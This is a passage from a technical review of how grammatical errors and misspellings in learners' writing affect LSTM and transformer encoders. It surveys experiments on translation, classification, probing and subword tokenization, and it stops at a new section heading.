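In the simple unit, suppose replacing the second input with 0 also raises the share of the old state that the unit keeps from 0.5 to 0.9 at the third and fourth steps. The states are then 1, 0.5, 3.45 and 7.105. With the share fixed at 0.5, the error lowered the final state by 0.5, but now it raises it by 0.98. If the share instead fell to 0 at the last step, the final state would be 4 regardless of the earlier inputs.

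Training on clean text does not determine which of these happens. It adjusts the weights to reduce the loss on the training sentences, and if none of them contains anything like "after he growing up", the network's response to that phrase is a by-product of what it learned from other sentences. The response may be harmless if "after", "he" and "growing" move the state close to where "after he grows" would have.

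Some experiments on trained LSTMs suggest that large, runaway effects are unlikely. In *A recurrent neural network without chaos*, Laurent and von Brecht (2016) trained an LSTM on newspaper text and ran it on the same real words from two very different starting states. The two runs converged after about 70 steps. When they fed it zeros instead, two runs that began almost identically drifted far apart. Real input thus seems to keep the state from diverging. But 70 steps is longer than most sentences, so an error could easily still affect the state at the end of the sentence. The experiment also changed the starting state rather than a word in the middle of the text.

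Vakilipourtakalou and Mou (2020), in *How Chaotic Are Recurrent Neural Networks?*, found no chaos in networks trained on *Anna Karenina*, even with zero input. They ran about 15,000 trajectories in each setting, and every one settled into a repeating loop or a fixed point. However, their networks were generating text from their own previous output, not encoding a sentence that somebody else wrote.

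### Which disturbances matter most?

In *Sharp Nearby, Fuzzy Far Away*, Khandelwal, He and colleagues (2018) give a better idea of what kinds of disturbance an LSTM is sensitive to. They trained LSTM language models, which predict each word from the words before it, on ordinary text. At test time they shuffled, reversed or removed some of the earlier words and measured how much worse the predictions became.

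Reordering the words within a 20-word window considerably harmed predictions if the window was right before the predicted word, but did very little harm if it was more than 20 words back. Beyond 50 words, order had almost no effect, though the choice of words still mattered. (*Multi-scale Transformer Language Models* (2020) reports a similar pattern for transformers.) Sentences in these datasets average 21 to 24 words, so a learner's word-order error usually falls within the range where the network is sensitive to order.

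When Khandelwal and colleagues removed all nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs more than five words before the word being predicted, perplexity, a measure of how badly the model predicts, rose by about 65%. Removing the same number of words at random raised it by 17%, and removing function words, such as articles and prepositions, had a similar effect to removing words at random. If this carries over to sentence encoding, a missing article should do less damage than a wrong noun or verb. However, no learner leaves out every article and preposition, and Khandelwal and colleagues note that their figures are upper bounds, since a model trained on such text would probably predict better.

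Some grammatical errors may barely change a recurrent encoder's hidden states. Marvin and Linzen (2018), in *Targeted Syntactic Evaluation of Language Models*, built pairs of sentences that differ in one grammatical point, such as subject-verb agreement, and checked whether an LSTM gave the correct sentence the higher probability. The LSTM did poorly on many constructions, and far worse than people. A network that fails this test may also produce similar states for both sentences, though the test did not compare the states.

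Hashemzadeh, Kaufeld and colleagues (2020), in *From Language to Language-ish*, gave an LSTM text with broken grammar or meaning. For some kinds of nonsense, the LSTM's states still had a statistically significant relationship to people's brain activity. So the states evidently keep some structure even when the text is much more garbled than a learner's.

### Learners' answers about photographs

Rei's system for judging whether an answer fits a photograph represents a sentence by the last state of an LSTM. Rei wrote that misspellings are a problem and that grammatical mistakes absent from the training text also "will cause trouble for the LSTM composition function".

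Rei trained the system on the Flickr30k photo captions and tested it on 543 answers by English learners. Each answer appeared once with its own photograph and once with a random one, and the system had to tell which pairs matched. Guessing would be right 50% of the time. In a second test, the system had to choose the right photograph for a caption from six, and guessing would be right 16.7% of the time. Rei started with a basic system and made three changes, each added to the ones before. The figures are percentages of correct decisions, and those for learners are averages over ten training runs.

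| System | Learner answers | Captions |
|---|---|---|
| Basic LSTM system | 68.2 | 72.6 |
| + filter on the image, set by the sentence | 69.6 | 76.5 |
| + new scoring and loss functions | 71.1 | 83.8 |
| + dropout | 75.4 | 87.4 |

Dropout sets randomly chosen numbers to 0 during training, so that the network does not depend too much on any one of them. Rei applied it to half the numbers in each word vector and each image vector, partly to make the system more robust to learners' errors. Dropout brought the largest gain in accuracy on the learner answers, 4.3 points.

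This gain does not show that errors had been holding the system back, because dropout also added 3.6 points on the captions, which are not learner text. It removed about 22% of the system's wrong decisions on captions, but only 15% on learner answers. Rei also applied dropout to words and images together, so some of the gain may have nothing to do with language. Among the 50 learner answers that the system ranked as most clearly off-topic, the share that really were off-topic fell from 92.2% to 89.8% with dropout.

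The learners' answers differed from the captions in content as well as in errors. Some students described the photograph, but others wrote about a personal memory or made up a story. A system trained on captions would probably have trouble with such answers even if they were written in perfect English.

Rei's sample scores don't show a clear effect of errors either. A sentence beginning "In this picture there are lot of people" got a positive score of 0.65, despite the missing article. A long sentence about the same street scene, with "a women" and "lots of bag", got −2.75, although it was on topic. Rei's explanation is that the LSTM lost some of the information because the sentence was much longer and more convoluted than most captions. The low score of −2.16 for the sentence with "coulorful" was correct, because its writer was describing a diving trip and not the street.

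As with misspellings, Rei did not test corrected versions of the answers. The remark about the LSTM is therefore a reasonable explanation of a possible weakness that the study did not measure.

### A recurrent encoder that did badly for another reason

Rei and Cummins seem to provide stronger evidence. They tested several ways of matching a learner's sentence to the essay question it answered. One was Skip-Thoughts, a recurrent encoder whose gated units are a simplified version of the LSTM. The others included a plain sum of word2vec vectors, a sum with a learned weight for each word, and a count of shared words that gives rare words more weight.

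The sentences came from FCE, with 60 possible questions, and from the International Corpus of Learner English (ICLE), with 13. The table gives the percentage of sentences matched to the right question.

| Method | FCE | ICLE |
|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 1.8 | 7.7 |
| Always the most common question | 22.4 | 28.0 |
| Skip-Thoughts | 2.8 | 21.9 |
| Plain sum of word vectors | 14.1 | 32.8 |
| Sum with learned weights | 24.2 | 51.5 |
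| Shared words | 37.2 | 32.3 |

On FCE, the recurrent encoder was barely better than chance, and a plain sum was five times as accurate. A plain sum ignores word order, so the recurrent encoder's lower accuracy could be due to the ungrammatical sentences in its input.

Rei and Cummins offer a simpler explanation. Skip-Thoughts was trained on a large collection of unpublished books to predict the words of the sentences before and after each sentence. They suggest that this taught it patterns of syntax and phrasing, whereas the task depended on general topic. They note that earlier research also found that Skip-Thoughts vectors worked well as input to a trained classifier but poorly when researchers compared them directly. The learned weights, by contrast, came from training that rewarded similar vectors for nearby sentences, which is much closer to the task.

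If that explanation is right, Skip-Thoughts would also have done badly on corrected essays. FCE includes corrections, so Rei and Cummins could have tested this, but they did not. Their results are therefore weak evidence about harm from errors.

### Comparing a sentence with its correction

Yin and colleagues tested the effect of grammatical errors directly by giving two recurrent encoders, InferSent and ELMo, the same sentences with and without errors. They also tested transformers. Three other experiments test the effect on recurrent encoders less directly, each in a different way.

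Nishimwe, Sagot and Bawden (2024), in *Making Sentence Embeddings Robust to User-Generated Content*, measured how far nonstandard writing moves a sentence's vector in LASER, a multilingual encoder with five bidirectional LSTM layers. They computed the cosine distance (1 minus the cosine) between the vector of each original sentence and the vector of a version that people had put into standard English. The average distance was 0.03 for tweets and 0.09 for Reddit posts.

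These movements are small. In a separate set of translated sentences, even the language that LASER placed closest to English was 0.07 away on average. When Nishimwe and colleagues used the vectors to search all the standard sentences for the one matching each nonstandard sentence, the search failed for only 0.1% of the tweets and 4.06% of the Reddit posts.

A small movement can still matter in a harder task. In a search for the English sentence that matched a German translation, LASER failed 0.83% of the time when the Reddit posts were in standard English and 6.56% when they were left as written.

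Nishimwe and colleagues also altered clean sentences with a program. Keyboard typos moved the vector by 0.07 on average, confusions between words that sound alike, such as "their" and "there", by 0.05, and common misspellings by 0.04. Switching between "I am" and "I'm" moved it by 0.00 to two decimal places, probably because both forms are frequent in ordinary text. The program may have changed more words for some types of change than for others, so the figures do not rank the errors by severity. LASER splits words into pieces, so a misspelled word still has some vectors. None of the text came from learners. It contained mostly slang, abbreviations and misspellings, with little of the grammar typical of L2 writing.

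*Neural Machine Translation of Text from Non-Native Speakers* (2018), by Anastasopoulos, Lui and colleagues, deals with grammar. They trained an LSTM system to translate English into Spanish, using about two million sentence pairs from the European Parliament. Then they used a program to insert one error into each of 3,000 clean news sentences where possible. For the grammatical errors, it followed the error patterns in NUCLE.

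They scored the translations with BLEU, which runs from 0 to 100 and measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one. The system scored 26.62 on the clean sentences. The table shows how many points it lost with each kind of error. For the last column, Anastasopoulos and colleagues trained systems on the clean sentences plus copies with the same kind of error, and measured each system's loss relative to its own score on clean text.

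| Error | Loss after clean training | Loss after training with that error |
|---|---|---|
| Noun number | 3.28 | 1.03 |
| One letter deleted | 2.54 | 1.08 |
| Article | 1.27 | 0.29 |
| Preposition | 0.99 | 0.30 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 0.56 | 0.38 |

Only the error changes here, so it must cause the loss. The last column also suggests that unfamiliarity is much of the problem for articles and prepositions, since most of the loss from those errors disappeared once the system was trained on similar ones. The benefit was fairly specific to the type of error. Training on article errors, for example, reduced the loss from noun-number errors only from 3.28 to 2.95.

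Some kinds of error do more harm than others, probably as much because they change the meaning as because of how the network processes them. If a program changes "votes" to "vote", a faithful Spanish translation will be singular, and its mismatch with the plural in the human translation will lower its BLEU score. An agreement error such as "Islamists wins" leaves the subject plural, so the translation can still be correct. The program could introduce an agreement error in only 82% of the sentences, so the measured loss slightly understates the harm these errors do.

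The same LSTM system translated real learner sentences from JFLEG. On the test set, it scored 22.8 BLEU on the original sentences and an average of 25.2 on four corrected versions. The gap was smaller on the development set, 27.1 against 28.0. Part of each gap may be due to JFLEG's corrections rewriting sentences for fluency as well as fixing errors. In all of these results, BLEU measures the whole translation system, not just the encoder.

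The clearest result with real grammatical errors comes from learners of Chinese. *Semantic Role Labeling for Learner Chinese* (Lin, Duan and colleagues, 2018) tested three systems on 600 sentences by speakers of English, Japanese, Russian and Arabic, each paired with a correction. The systems label who did what to whom in a sentence, and were trained on standard Chinese. One was a stack of bidirectional LSTMs with no grammatical information beyond what it had learned in training. The other two first used a parser to analyze the sentence's structure. The table gives F-scores, which combine the share of a system's labels that were correct with the share of the correct labels that it found.

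| System | Corrected | As written | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs only | 74.12 | 68.71 | 5.41 |
| With a neural parser | 73.94 | 70.30 | 3.64 |
| With an older statistical parser | 72.87 | 69.28 | 3.59 |

The LSTM system was the best of the three on corrected sentences and the worst on the originals. Its score fell most for Japanese speakers, by 7.60 points, and least for Arabic speakers, by 2.40. The originals were not hard for people to understand. Two linguistics students labelled the sentences independently, and their agreement was at most about two points lower on the originals than on the corrections.

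Lin and colleagues think a parser helps because it can analyse the well-formed parts of a faulty sentence correctly, which limits how much of the analysis the error affects. The LSTM system more often misjudged where a phrase began or ended. For example, one learner's sentence opened with a faulty phrase about speaking Chinese quickly, followed by "for me" and then "very hard". The LSTM system treated everything before "very hard" as a single unit, while the parser separated "for me" from the rest.

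A parser did not help with every error. One learner wrote "I often cook Chinese food" with a Chinese verb that already means "cook a meal" and so cannot take an object. Both the LSTM system and the system with the neural parser still labelled "Chinese food" as the object. The learner presumably meant that, but the annotation rules counted it as a mistake, so not every lost point reflects a misunderstanding. Because the system labels individual words, its scores show that real errors disturb an LSTM's states, but not how far they would move a single vector for the whole sentence.

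## Do grammatical errors hurt recurrent encoders more than transformers?

In the main published comparison, Yin and colleagues found that the same kinds of grammatical error changed more answers from two recurrent encoders than from two transformers. But the transformers had also been trained on more text, and other experiments suggest that training explains a good part of the difference.

### How a transformer combines words

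A transformer does not carry a running state from word to word. It starts with a vector for each token, which includes information about the token's position, and passes all the vectors through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called self-attention updates every token's vector using the others. The layer first multiplies each token's vector by three matrices of trained weights, which gives a query q, a key k and a value v. The output for token i is then a weighted average of the values:

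a_ij = exp(q_i · k_j / √d) / Σ_m exp(q_i · k_m / √d)

output_i = Σ_j a_ij v_j

Here d is the dimension of the query and key vectors, and a_ij is the weight that token i gives to token j. For each token i, the weights a_ij add up to 1. A layer has several attention heads, which do this calculation in parallel with different matrices.

An error can therefore affect every other word directly, not only through a chain of states. Suppose a token assigns weights of 0.4, 0.4 and 0.2 to three words with values 1, 1 and 3. The output is 1.4. If an error changes the 3 to 0 and the weights stay the same, the output falls to 0.8. But the error also changes the faulty word's key, and therefore its weight. If that weight fell to 0 and the others rose to 0.5, the output would be 1. If it rose to 0.6 and the others fell to 0.2, the output would be 0.4. As with the gates of an LSTM, the trained parameters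 determine whether the faulty word gets more or less weight, so the design alone doesn't guarantee that errors will do little harm.

### Four encoders and eight kinds of error

Yin and colleagues tested two recurrent encoders, InferSent and ELMo, and two transformers, BERT and RoBERTa. They used four language-understanding tasks:

- MRPC: do two sentences mean the same thing?
- MNLI: does one sentence follow from another, contradict it, or neither?
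- QNLI: does a sentence contain the answer to a question?
- SST-2: is a film review positive or negative?

Learner corpora lack labels for these tasks, so Yin and colleagues inserted synthetic errors into the clean test sentences. They chose eight error types common in NUCLE and gave each one a "confusion set" of possible substitutions.

| Error type | Possible substitutions |
|---|---|
| Article | a, an, the, or nothing |
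| Preposition | 29 prepositions, or nothing |
| Linking word | 17 words such as "however" and "which", or nothing |
| Noun number | Singular or plural |
| Subject-verb agreement | Verb with or without the third-person ending |
| Verb form | Present, past, progressive or perfect |
| Word choice | Ten synonyms from WordNet, a database of word meanings |
| Word order | An adverb swaps places with a neighbouring adjective, participle or modal verb |

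In one version of the test, a program added errors at random. It picked an error type according to its frequency in NUCLE, then a suitable position, then a substitution. For articles, prepositions and linking words, it was most likely to pick the substitutions that learners made most often in NUCLE.

In the other version, the program searched for the most damaging errors. The simplest method, greedy search, deleted each word in turn to find which mattered most to the model's answer. Starting with the most important word, it tried every allowed substitution and kept the one that most reduced the model's confidence in its answer. It stopped when the answer changed or when it reached the limit of 15% of the sentence's tokens. A beam search did the same but kept the five best versions at each step, and a genetic algorithm repeatedly combined and altered a population of 60 faulty sentences.

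The table gives the percentage of originally correct answers that the errors changed. MNLI has two test sets, one with the same kinds of text as the training data and one with different kinds.

| Errors and task | InferSent | ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, average | 6.8 | 7.1 | 4.9 | 4.0 |
| Greedy, MRPC | 53.4 | 60.8 | 31.3 | 20.5 |
| Greedy, MNLI (same kinds) | 36.5 | 29.6 | 28.8 | 20.7 |
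| Greedy, MNLI (different kinds) | 40.7 | 32.9 | 32.0 | 21.5 |
| Greedy, QNLI | 44.9 | 39.1 | 25.4 | 19.8 |
| Greedy, SST-2 | 43.4 | 37.6 | 33.5 | 31.1 |

Random errors changed between about 2% and 10% of the answers, depending on the encoder and the task. Yin and colleagues also report overall averages of 36% for InferSent, 33% for ELMo, 26% for BERT and 20% for RoBERTa, which evidently combine random and worst-case errors. The averages for worst-case errors alone are about 48% for InferSent, 45% for ELMo, 35% for BERT and 27% for RoBERTa, so the encoders rank the same either way.

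Each encoder's percentage is based only on the sentences it originally got right, so the encoders were tested on slightly different sentences. Yin and colleagues therefore repeated the greedy search on sentences all the models answered correctly. On MRPC, the errors changed 46.8% of answers for ELMo, 22.1% for BERT and 14.4% for RoBERTa. On SST-2, the figures were much closer, at 33.9%, 30.0% and 28.2%.

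On another task, finding the names of people, places and organisations, errors hurt the recurrent encoder, ELMo, only slightly more than the transformers. Greedy errors, which changed only the words around the names, lowered the F1 score by 17.8 points for ELMo, 17.1 for BERT and 15.8 for RoBERTa.

### How realistic were the errors?

The random errors changed 12.5% to 14.5% of tokens, compared with about 6% in NUCLE, so the models would presumably lose fewer correct answers on a typical NUCLE essay than the table suggests.

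The worst-case searches altered only 7% to 10% of tokens, but they selected errors that mislead the classifier, which learners don't do. The results show how badly a few errors can affect a model, not how often this happens. When Yin and colleagues raised the limit on the number of errors in MNLI, the share of changed answers rose almost linearly, reaching about 70% on average when a fifth of the tokens were wrong.

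Some substitutions also changed a sentence's meaning, making a different answer reasonable. Two of the researchers checked 200 examples in which greedy errors had been used against BERT, and they gave the same answer before and after the errors for about 88% of them. Some of the remaining 12% may reflect ordinary disagreement, since the original MNLI annotators agreed only about 92% of the time.

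Word-choice errors were the most common substitutions in the searches. In the successful greedy attacks on BERT in MNLI, they made up 1,129 of 2,606 substitutions, or 43%. This doesn't show that they are the most harmful kind of error, because the program could try ten synonyms for each word but only one alternative for a singular noun, which gave it many more chances to find a damaging word-choice error. Some of the synonyms are also unlike learners' errors. For example, "lots of fun" in one film review became "lots of merriment", which a learner wouldn't usually write.

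Agreement errors came second, with 538 substitutions. The number of options can't explain this, since each verb had only one alternative form. Noun-number errors also had one alternative, and the search used them only 128 times. In the LSTM translation experiment by Anastasopoulos and colleagues, noun-number errors did the most harm and agreement errors the least. The difference in tasks probably explains some of this contrast, since a wrong plural seldom changes whether one sentence follows from another.

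### Architecture or training?

On MNLI, greedily chosen errors changed RoBERTa's answers about 8 to 11 percentage points less often than BERT's. The difference between BERT and the recurrent ELMo was less than one point. BERT and RoBERTa have the same architecture, so the difference between them must come from training. RoBERTa was trained on 160 gigabytes of text, ten times as much as BERT, and for longer with a modified method.

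ELMo and BERT also differ in training. ELMo was trained on about a billion words, less text than BERT. Yin and colleagues kept ELMo's weights fixed and trained new LSTM layers on top of it, whereas they fine-tuned the transformers, continuing to train the whole encoder on each task. The encoders that were hurt least by errors were also the most accurate on clean text. On MNLI, accuracy rose from 69% for InferSent to 75% for ELMo, 84% for BERT and 88% for RoBERTa. It may take a larger change to the input to alter a more confident model's answer. Yin and colleagues suggested that more pretraining data might help, and left a detailed study of architecture to later work.

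A better test of architecture would compare an LSTM with a transformer without pretraining. In *On the Robustness of Self-Attentive Models*, Hsieh, Cheng and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM, a three-layer transformer without pretraining and a pretrained BERT to judge whether Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses were positive. They then took 100 reviews that all three models had judged correctly and tried to change each model's answer by replacing one word. The table gives the percentage of reviews for which they succeeded.

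| Method of replacing a word | LSTM | Transformer without pretraining | BERT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random word, random replacement | 1.1 | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Synonyms, tried word by word | 27 | 15 | 6 |
| Most damaging word, any replacement | 79 | 53 | 52 |
| Word with the highest attention | 62 | 35 | 17 |
| Word with the lowest attention | 16 | 32 | 11 |

With synonyms as replacements, the transformer without pretraining fell roughly midway between the LSTM and BERT, so both architecture and pretraining seem to have helped. When the search could use any replacement, almost all of the advantage came from the architecture. But replacing the word with the lowest attention reversed the order, misleading the transformer without pretraining twice as often as the LSTM.

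The experiment used word substitutions, not grammatical errors, and many of them changed the meaning. In the "any replacement" test against BERT, human raters gave only 65% of the altered reviews their original label. The experiment therefore supports some advantage for transformers when a word is wrong or out of place, but it doesn't show that the advantage extends to missing articles or verb endings.

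In *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, Moradi and Samwald (2021) included grammatical errors in a comparison of ELMo with the large versions of BERT and RoBERTa and with XLNet, a transformer that learns to predict the words of a sentence in many orders. The five tasks were classifying questions, judging sentiment, finding names, rating how similar two sentences are, and choosing answers to questions. A program made one change to each test sentence. The table gives the average number of points lost across the five tasks.

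| Change | ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa | XLNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters (typos and capitals) | 9.4 | 13.5 | 14.3 | 13.7 |
| Subject-verb agreement | 3.6 | 4.3 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Verb tense | 5.0 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 4.0 |
| Word order | 18.3 | 15.8 | 15.8 | 10.3 |

The scores of ELMo, the recurrent encoder, fell the most after changes of tense and word order, but the least after agreement errors and altered letters. Moradi and Samwald think altered letters lowered its scores less because it builds its word vectors from characters. Its scores also had less room to fall, since they were lower than the transformers' on clean text in every task. They were still lower after an agreement error.

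ELMo's weakness with word order fits its recurrent design. But XLNet and BERT are transformers of the same size, and the gap between them was more than twice the gap between BERT and ELMo. Moradi and Samwald attribute XLNet's result to its training method.

The word-order test was also harsher than most learners' errors. It turned "the most common eye color" into "the common most color eye". Twenty people judged a sample of sentences with reordered words, deleted words, synonyms or added negation, and found that about half no longer made sense. But they understood 94% of the sentences with other changes, such as agreement and tense errors, and thought the meaning was the same.

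In two experiments, a transformer's training data changed while its architecture stayed fixed. *Physics of Language Models* (2023) describes GPT models (transformers that write text one token at a time) trained on sentences from an artificial grammar. Models trained only on clean sentences were about 30% accurate at completing a sentence whose opening contained errors. Accuracy improved when the training data included some corrupted sentences.

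Yin and colleagues retrained BERT on MRPC with a mixture of clean examples and examples containing greedy errors. Adding a small number of examples with errors raised its accuracy on test sentences with errors from 46% to 82%, close to the 86% that BERT originally scored on clean text. Its accuracy on clean sentences barely changed. The test errors came from the same program as the training errors, however, so this doesn't show that the retrained model would handle real learners' errors as well. The search had also chosen errors that misled the original BERT. If the retrained model was tested on those same sentences, some of its improvement may reflect that the errors weren't chosen to mislead it.

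### Detecting errors from an encoder's vectors

An error might do little harm because the encoder's vectors contain no information about it, or because they represent it in a way that later layers can adjust for. Researchers can distinguish these cases to some extent with a probe, a small classifier trained on the encoder's vectors while the encoder is kept fixed. If the probe can separate faulty sentences from correct ones, the vectors must contain information about the error.

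For each of the eight error types, Yin and colleagues took 10,000 sentences and inserted one or two errors into half of them. They trained a probe on each layer of ELMo, BERT and RoBERTa to classify sentences as correct or incorrect, so guessing would be right half the time. They also checked whether the two words the probe weighted most included the error, although the training labels did not mark where the errors were. The table gives the average accuracy across error types for each encoder's best layers, with the input embeddings (the vectors before any context is added) for comparison.

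| Test | ELMo | BERT | RoBERTa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the sentence correct? Input embeddings | 65.8 | 64.7 | 66.0 |
| Is the sentence correct? Best layers | 84.3 | 87.8 | 90.4 |
| Where is the error? Input embeddings | 18.7 | 48.6 | 53.4 |
| Where is the error? Best layers | 63.3 | 79.3 | 80.3 |

All three encoders gained most of their information about errors by combining words. The recurrent ELMo was only 3.5 points behind BERT at detecting a faulty sentence, but much further behind at locating the error. Agreement errors were the easiest to detect, at 93% to 96%, and word-order errors were the hardest, at 71% to 76%.

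Probes detected errors best from RoBERTa's vectors, and errors also caused RoBERTa to lose the fewest correct answers. So a failure to encode errors can't explain its robustness. The probe results don't explain it either, because a task model may not use all the information in its encoder's vectors.

Recent language models give similar results. In *Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026), Wang, Qiu and colleagues trained probes on six models with one to nine billion parameters, using correct sentences and faulty ones in which random words had been inserted, deleted or shuffled. The probes distinguished correct from incorrect sentences in three standard English collections better than the models' own sentence probabilities did. The middle layers generally worked best, as they had in BERT. Probes trained on English also worked to some extent in other languages.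 For Swedish, the best probe ranked a correct sentence above an incorrect one 83% of the time, compared with 66% for sentence probabilities.

Li and Kim (2026), in *Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models*, used an even simpler probe. They averaged a model's vectors for grammatical sentences, μ¹, and for ungrammatical ones, μ⁰, and took the difference:

θ = μ¹ − μ⁰

The probe, a vector θ, was built from examples in linguistics papers and a textbook. It classified a new sentence as grammatical if θ · x was above zero, where x was the sentence's vector after centring. The probe was tested on 67 sets of sentences, each about one point of grammar. It did clearly better than chance on 13% of the sets for the smallest of 25 models, which has 14 million parameters, and on 94% for a model with 14 billion.

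The probe might have been detecting improbable sentences rather than ungrammatical ones. To check, Li and Kim built further probes from improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones. No model's average accuracy fell by more than 3.2 points.

All 25 models are transformers, so the variation between them shows how much size and training can matter within one architecture. But the test sentences came from linguists and templates, and each differs from its correct version in one deliberate way, whereas learners' sentences often contain several errors at once.

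Yin and colleagues used real learners' errors to study how an error affects BERT's predictions of the words around it. They took about 12,500 pairs of sentences from NUCLE that differed in a single word, hid one of the other words, and had BERT predict it. In "the financial burden of these group of people", the error "these" lowered the probability of "group" by 0.41 compared with the correct "this". It lowered the probability of the "of" before "these" by 0.09 and of the "of" after "group" by 0.02.

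The pattern was similar across the pairs, with the largest effects on words close to the error or grammatically tied to it. Article errors mostly affected the words that followed, and agreement errors mostly affected the words before the verb, where the subject usually is. Because the test covered only BERT, it can't show whether errors spread further in a recurrent encoder.

### Learners' sentences in a transformer translator

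In *An Analysis of Source-Side Grammatical Errors in NMT*, Anastasopoulos (2019) gave real learners' sentences to one of the best English-to-German translation systems of the time, a combination of six transformers. The 218,500 sentences came from NUCLE, FCE, Lang-8 and other corpora with corrections. He had no human translations to compare against, so he compared the system's translation of each original sentence with its translation of the corrected one.

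The two translations were identical for only 17.6% of the sentences. The share was about 32% for sentences with one error, 13% for those with two and 6% for those with three. It also rose with proficiency, from 18% for beginners to 29% for advanced learners.

To compare the change in the translation with the change in the source, Anastasopoulos used a ratio:

NR = (100 − BLEU(y, y′)) / (100 − BLEU(x, x′))

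Here x is the learner's sentence, x′ is its correction, and y and y′ are their translations. A ratio above 1 means the translations differ more than the English sentences do. The ratio averaged about 2.5.

This makes the system look worse than it probably was. A small change in the English can lead the system to choose different but equally good German words, such as "will" instead of "möchte" for "wants", and both measures count this as a difference. They therefore don't measure how often an error made the translation wrong.

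The differences between error types are more informative. Anastasopoulos calculated how often each type left the translation unchanged in sentences with one error. The average was 11%, but the rate was 22% for agreement errors and wrongly formed verbs such as "danceing", and 17% for word-order errors. For a wrong noun, verb, adverb or conjunction, it was between 3% and 7%. These errors often change what the sentence means, so a faithful translation should change too.

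Anastasopoulos suggested that self-attention might make word-order errors easier to handle, because a transformer gets information about order only from token positions. A second possible reason Anastasopoulos gave was that the system had also trained on a large amount of English machine-translated from German, which probably contained errors. Anastasopoulos did not try to separate the two explanations, and there was no recurrent system for comparison.

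### How translation encoders handle an error

*A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors* (Issam, Semerci and colleagues, 2025) examines what happens inside a transformer translation model when its input contains grammatical errors. The researchers tested four families of translation model on speeches from the European Parliament, inserting one article, preposition or noun-number error into each sentence where possible. They scored the translations with COMET, a trained model that compares a translation with the source and a human translation.

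The table gives the average loss for English to Spanish, where the original models scored about 78 on clean text. Issam and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on clean speeches to check whether any improvement came simply from training on speeches.

| Error | Original models | Fine-tuned on clean text | Fine-tuned on text with that error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| Noun number | 0.83 | 0.88 | 0.09 |
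| Preposition | 1.01 | 0.81 | 0.25 |

Fine-tuning on clean speeches made little difference, but fine-tuning on text with errors eliminated most of the loss without lowering scores on clean text. When a program instead searched for the most damaging word endings and could change several words, the original models lost 2.6 to 5.1 points across the five language pairs. Fine-tuning on such errors reduced this loss to less than one point.

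Issam and colleagues think the encoder first detects an error and then moves the faulty word's vector towards that of the correct word. Probes on individual words support the detection step. The probes' accuracy generally rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. In the models fine-tuned on errors, it fell in the later layers, which is consistent with those layers removing signs of the error.

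The language also affected how easy an error was to detect. For noun-number errors, the best probe reached an F1 score of 0.48 in English and 0.84 in French. French articles and adjectives usually show whether a noun is singular or plural, so they give the encoder more evidence that the noun is wrong.

Issam and colleagues compared the vectors of faulty words with those of the correct words at each layer. The two sets generally became more alike in later layers, and almost identical by their measure in the models fine-tuned on errors. In the original models, this could happen without any correction, because both words take in information from the same surrounding sentence. The much closer match after fine-tuning is better evidence of correction, but the measure compares the overall pattern of the two sets, so it doesn't prove that each faulty word ended up with the same vector as the correct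 word.

They also switched off attention heads one at a time to find those that moved faulty words towards the correct form. For English article errors, these heads gave most weight to nouns and adjectives, which help determine the right article. The models fine-tuned on errors relied more on such heads in their later layers.

Issam and colleagues also fine-tuned different parts of the models on errors. Training only the encoder reduced the loss almost as much as training the whole model, but training only the decoder, which writes the translation, did not. At least for these short, synthetic errors, most of the improvement came from changes in how the model represented the source sentence. All four model families are transformers, so the experiment can't show whether a recurrent encoder would learn to correct errors in the same way.

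## What happens to a misspelled word in a model that uses subword tokens?

BERT, RoBERTa and nearly all current language models store a vector for each subword token. These tokens are words and pieces of words from a fixed inventory, often of 30,000 to 250,000 entries. A program called a tokenizer splits any word outside the inventory into pieces that are in it. A misspelled word therefore still has vectors, but they are the vectors of its pieces and may have little to do with the word's meaning.

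### How tokenizers split words

The most common method, byte-pair encoding, builds its inventory from a large sample of text. It starts with single characters, finds the most frequent pair of neighbouring tokens, and adds the merged pair as a new token. It repeats this until the inventory reaches a chosen size. The tokenizer then splits new text by applying the same merges in the same order.

Suppose the first two merges are t + h → th and th + e → the. The word "the" starts as t, h, e, becomes th, e, and ends as a single token. The misspelling "teh" starts as t, e, h and stays as three tokens because neither merge applies. But Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) point out in *TokSuite* that a tokenizer built from web text with many examples of "teh" is more likely to have a single token for it. Common misspellings therefore have an advantage over rare ones, as they do with word vectors.

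BERT uses a related method called WordPiece. It takes the longest token that matches the beginning of the word, then the longest that matches what is left, and so on. *Noisy Text Data* (2020) gives two examples. BERT's tokenizer splits "communicates" into "communicate" and "s", which leaves most of the meaning in one piece. But it splits "natuee", a misspelling of "nature", into "nat", "ue" and "e", none of which suggests nature.

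An error at the end of a word can do less damage. The tokenizer splits "robustness" into "robust" and "ness", and *Adv-BERT* (2020) shows that "robustnesss" becomes the same two tokens plus "s". *Analysing the Robustness of Dual Encoders for Dense Retrieval Against Misspellings* (2022) uses a similar example, "robustnessd", to explain why a search system built on BERT can handle some typos.

How a misspelled word is split also depends on the tokenizer. Most of the tokenizers that Altıntaş and colleagues compared split the old spelling "capitall" into "capit" and "all", but two split it into "capital" and "l". A subword tokenizer produces a single split, unlike fastText, which uses overlapping pieces, and one wrong letter can change the whole split.

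The survey *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (2025) describes how Benamar and colleagues (2022) tested this effect on two French versions of BERT. They compared the token vectors of 100 real misspellings from each of three collections with those of the correct words. The average cosine similarity was 0.19 for legal text, 0.27 for emails and 0.39 for medical text. Nguyen and Grieve found 0.71 for common English misspellings that had their own word vectors, though the languages and models differ.

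How much a misspelling lowers a model's accuracy on a task depends on which word is misspelled. In *Adv-BERT*, BERT's accuracy on a sentiment test was 92.9% before a program added one typo to each sentence. Accuracy fell to 69.0% when the typo was in the word with the most influence on the answer, to 86.1% when it was in a random word, and to 91.7% when it was in the word with the least influence.

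Splitting doesn't help when a misspelling forms another real word, such as "weak" for "week", because that word has its own token. When Altıntaş and colleagues changed "The number of days in a week is" to "The number of days in a weak is", six of the 14 models they tested no longer chose the right answer.

### Wrong letters and missing words

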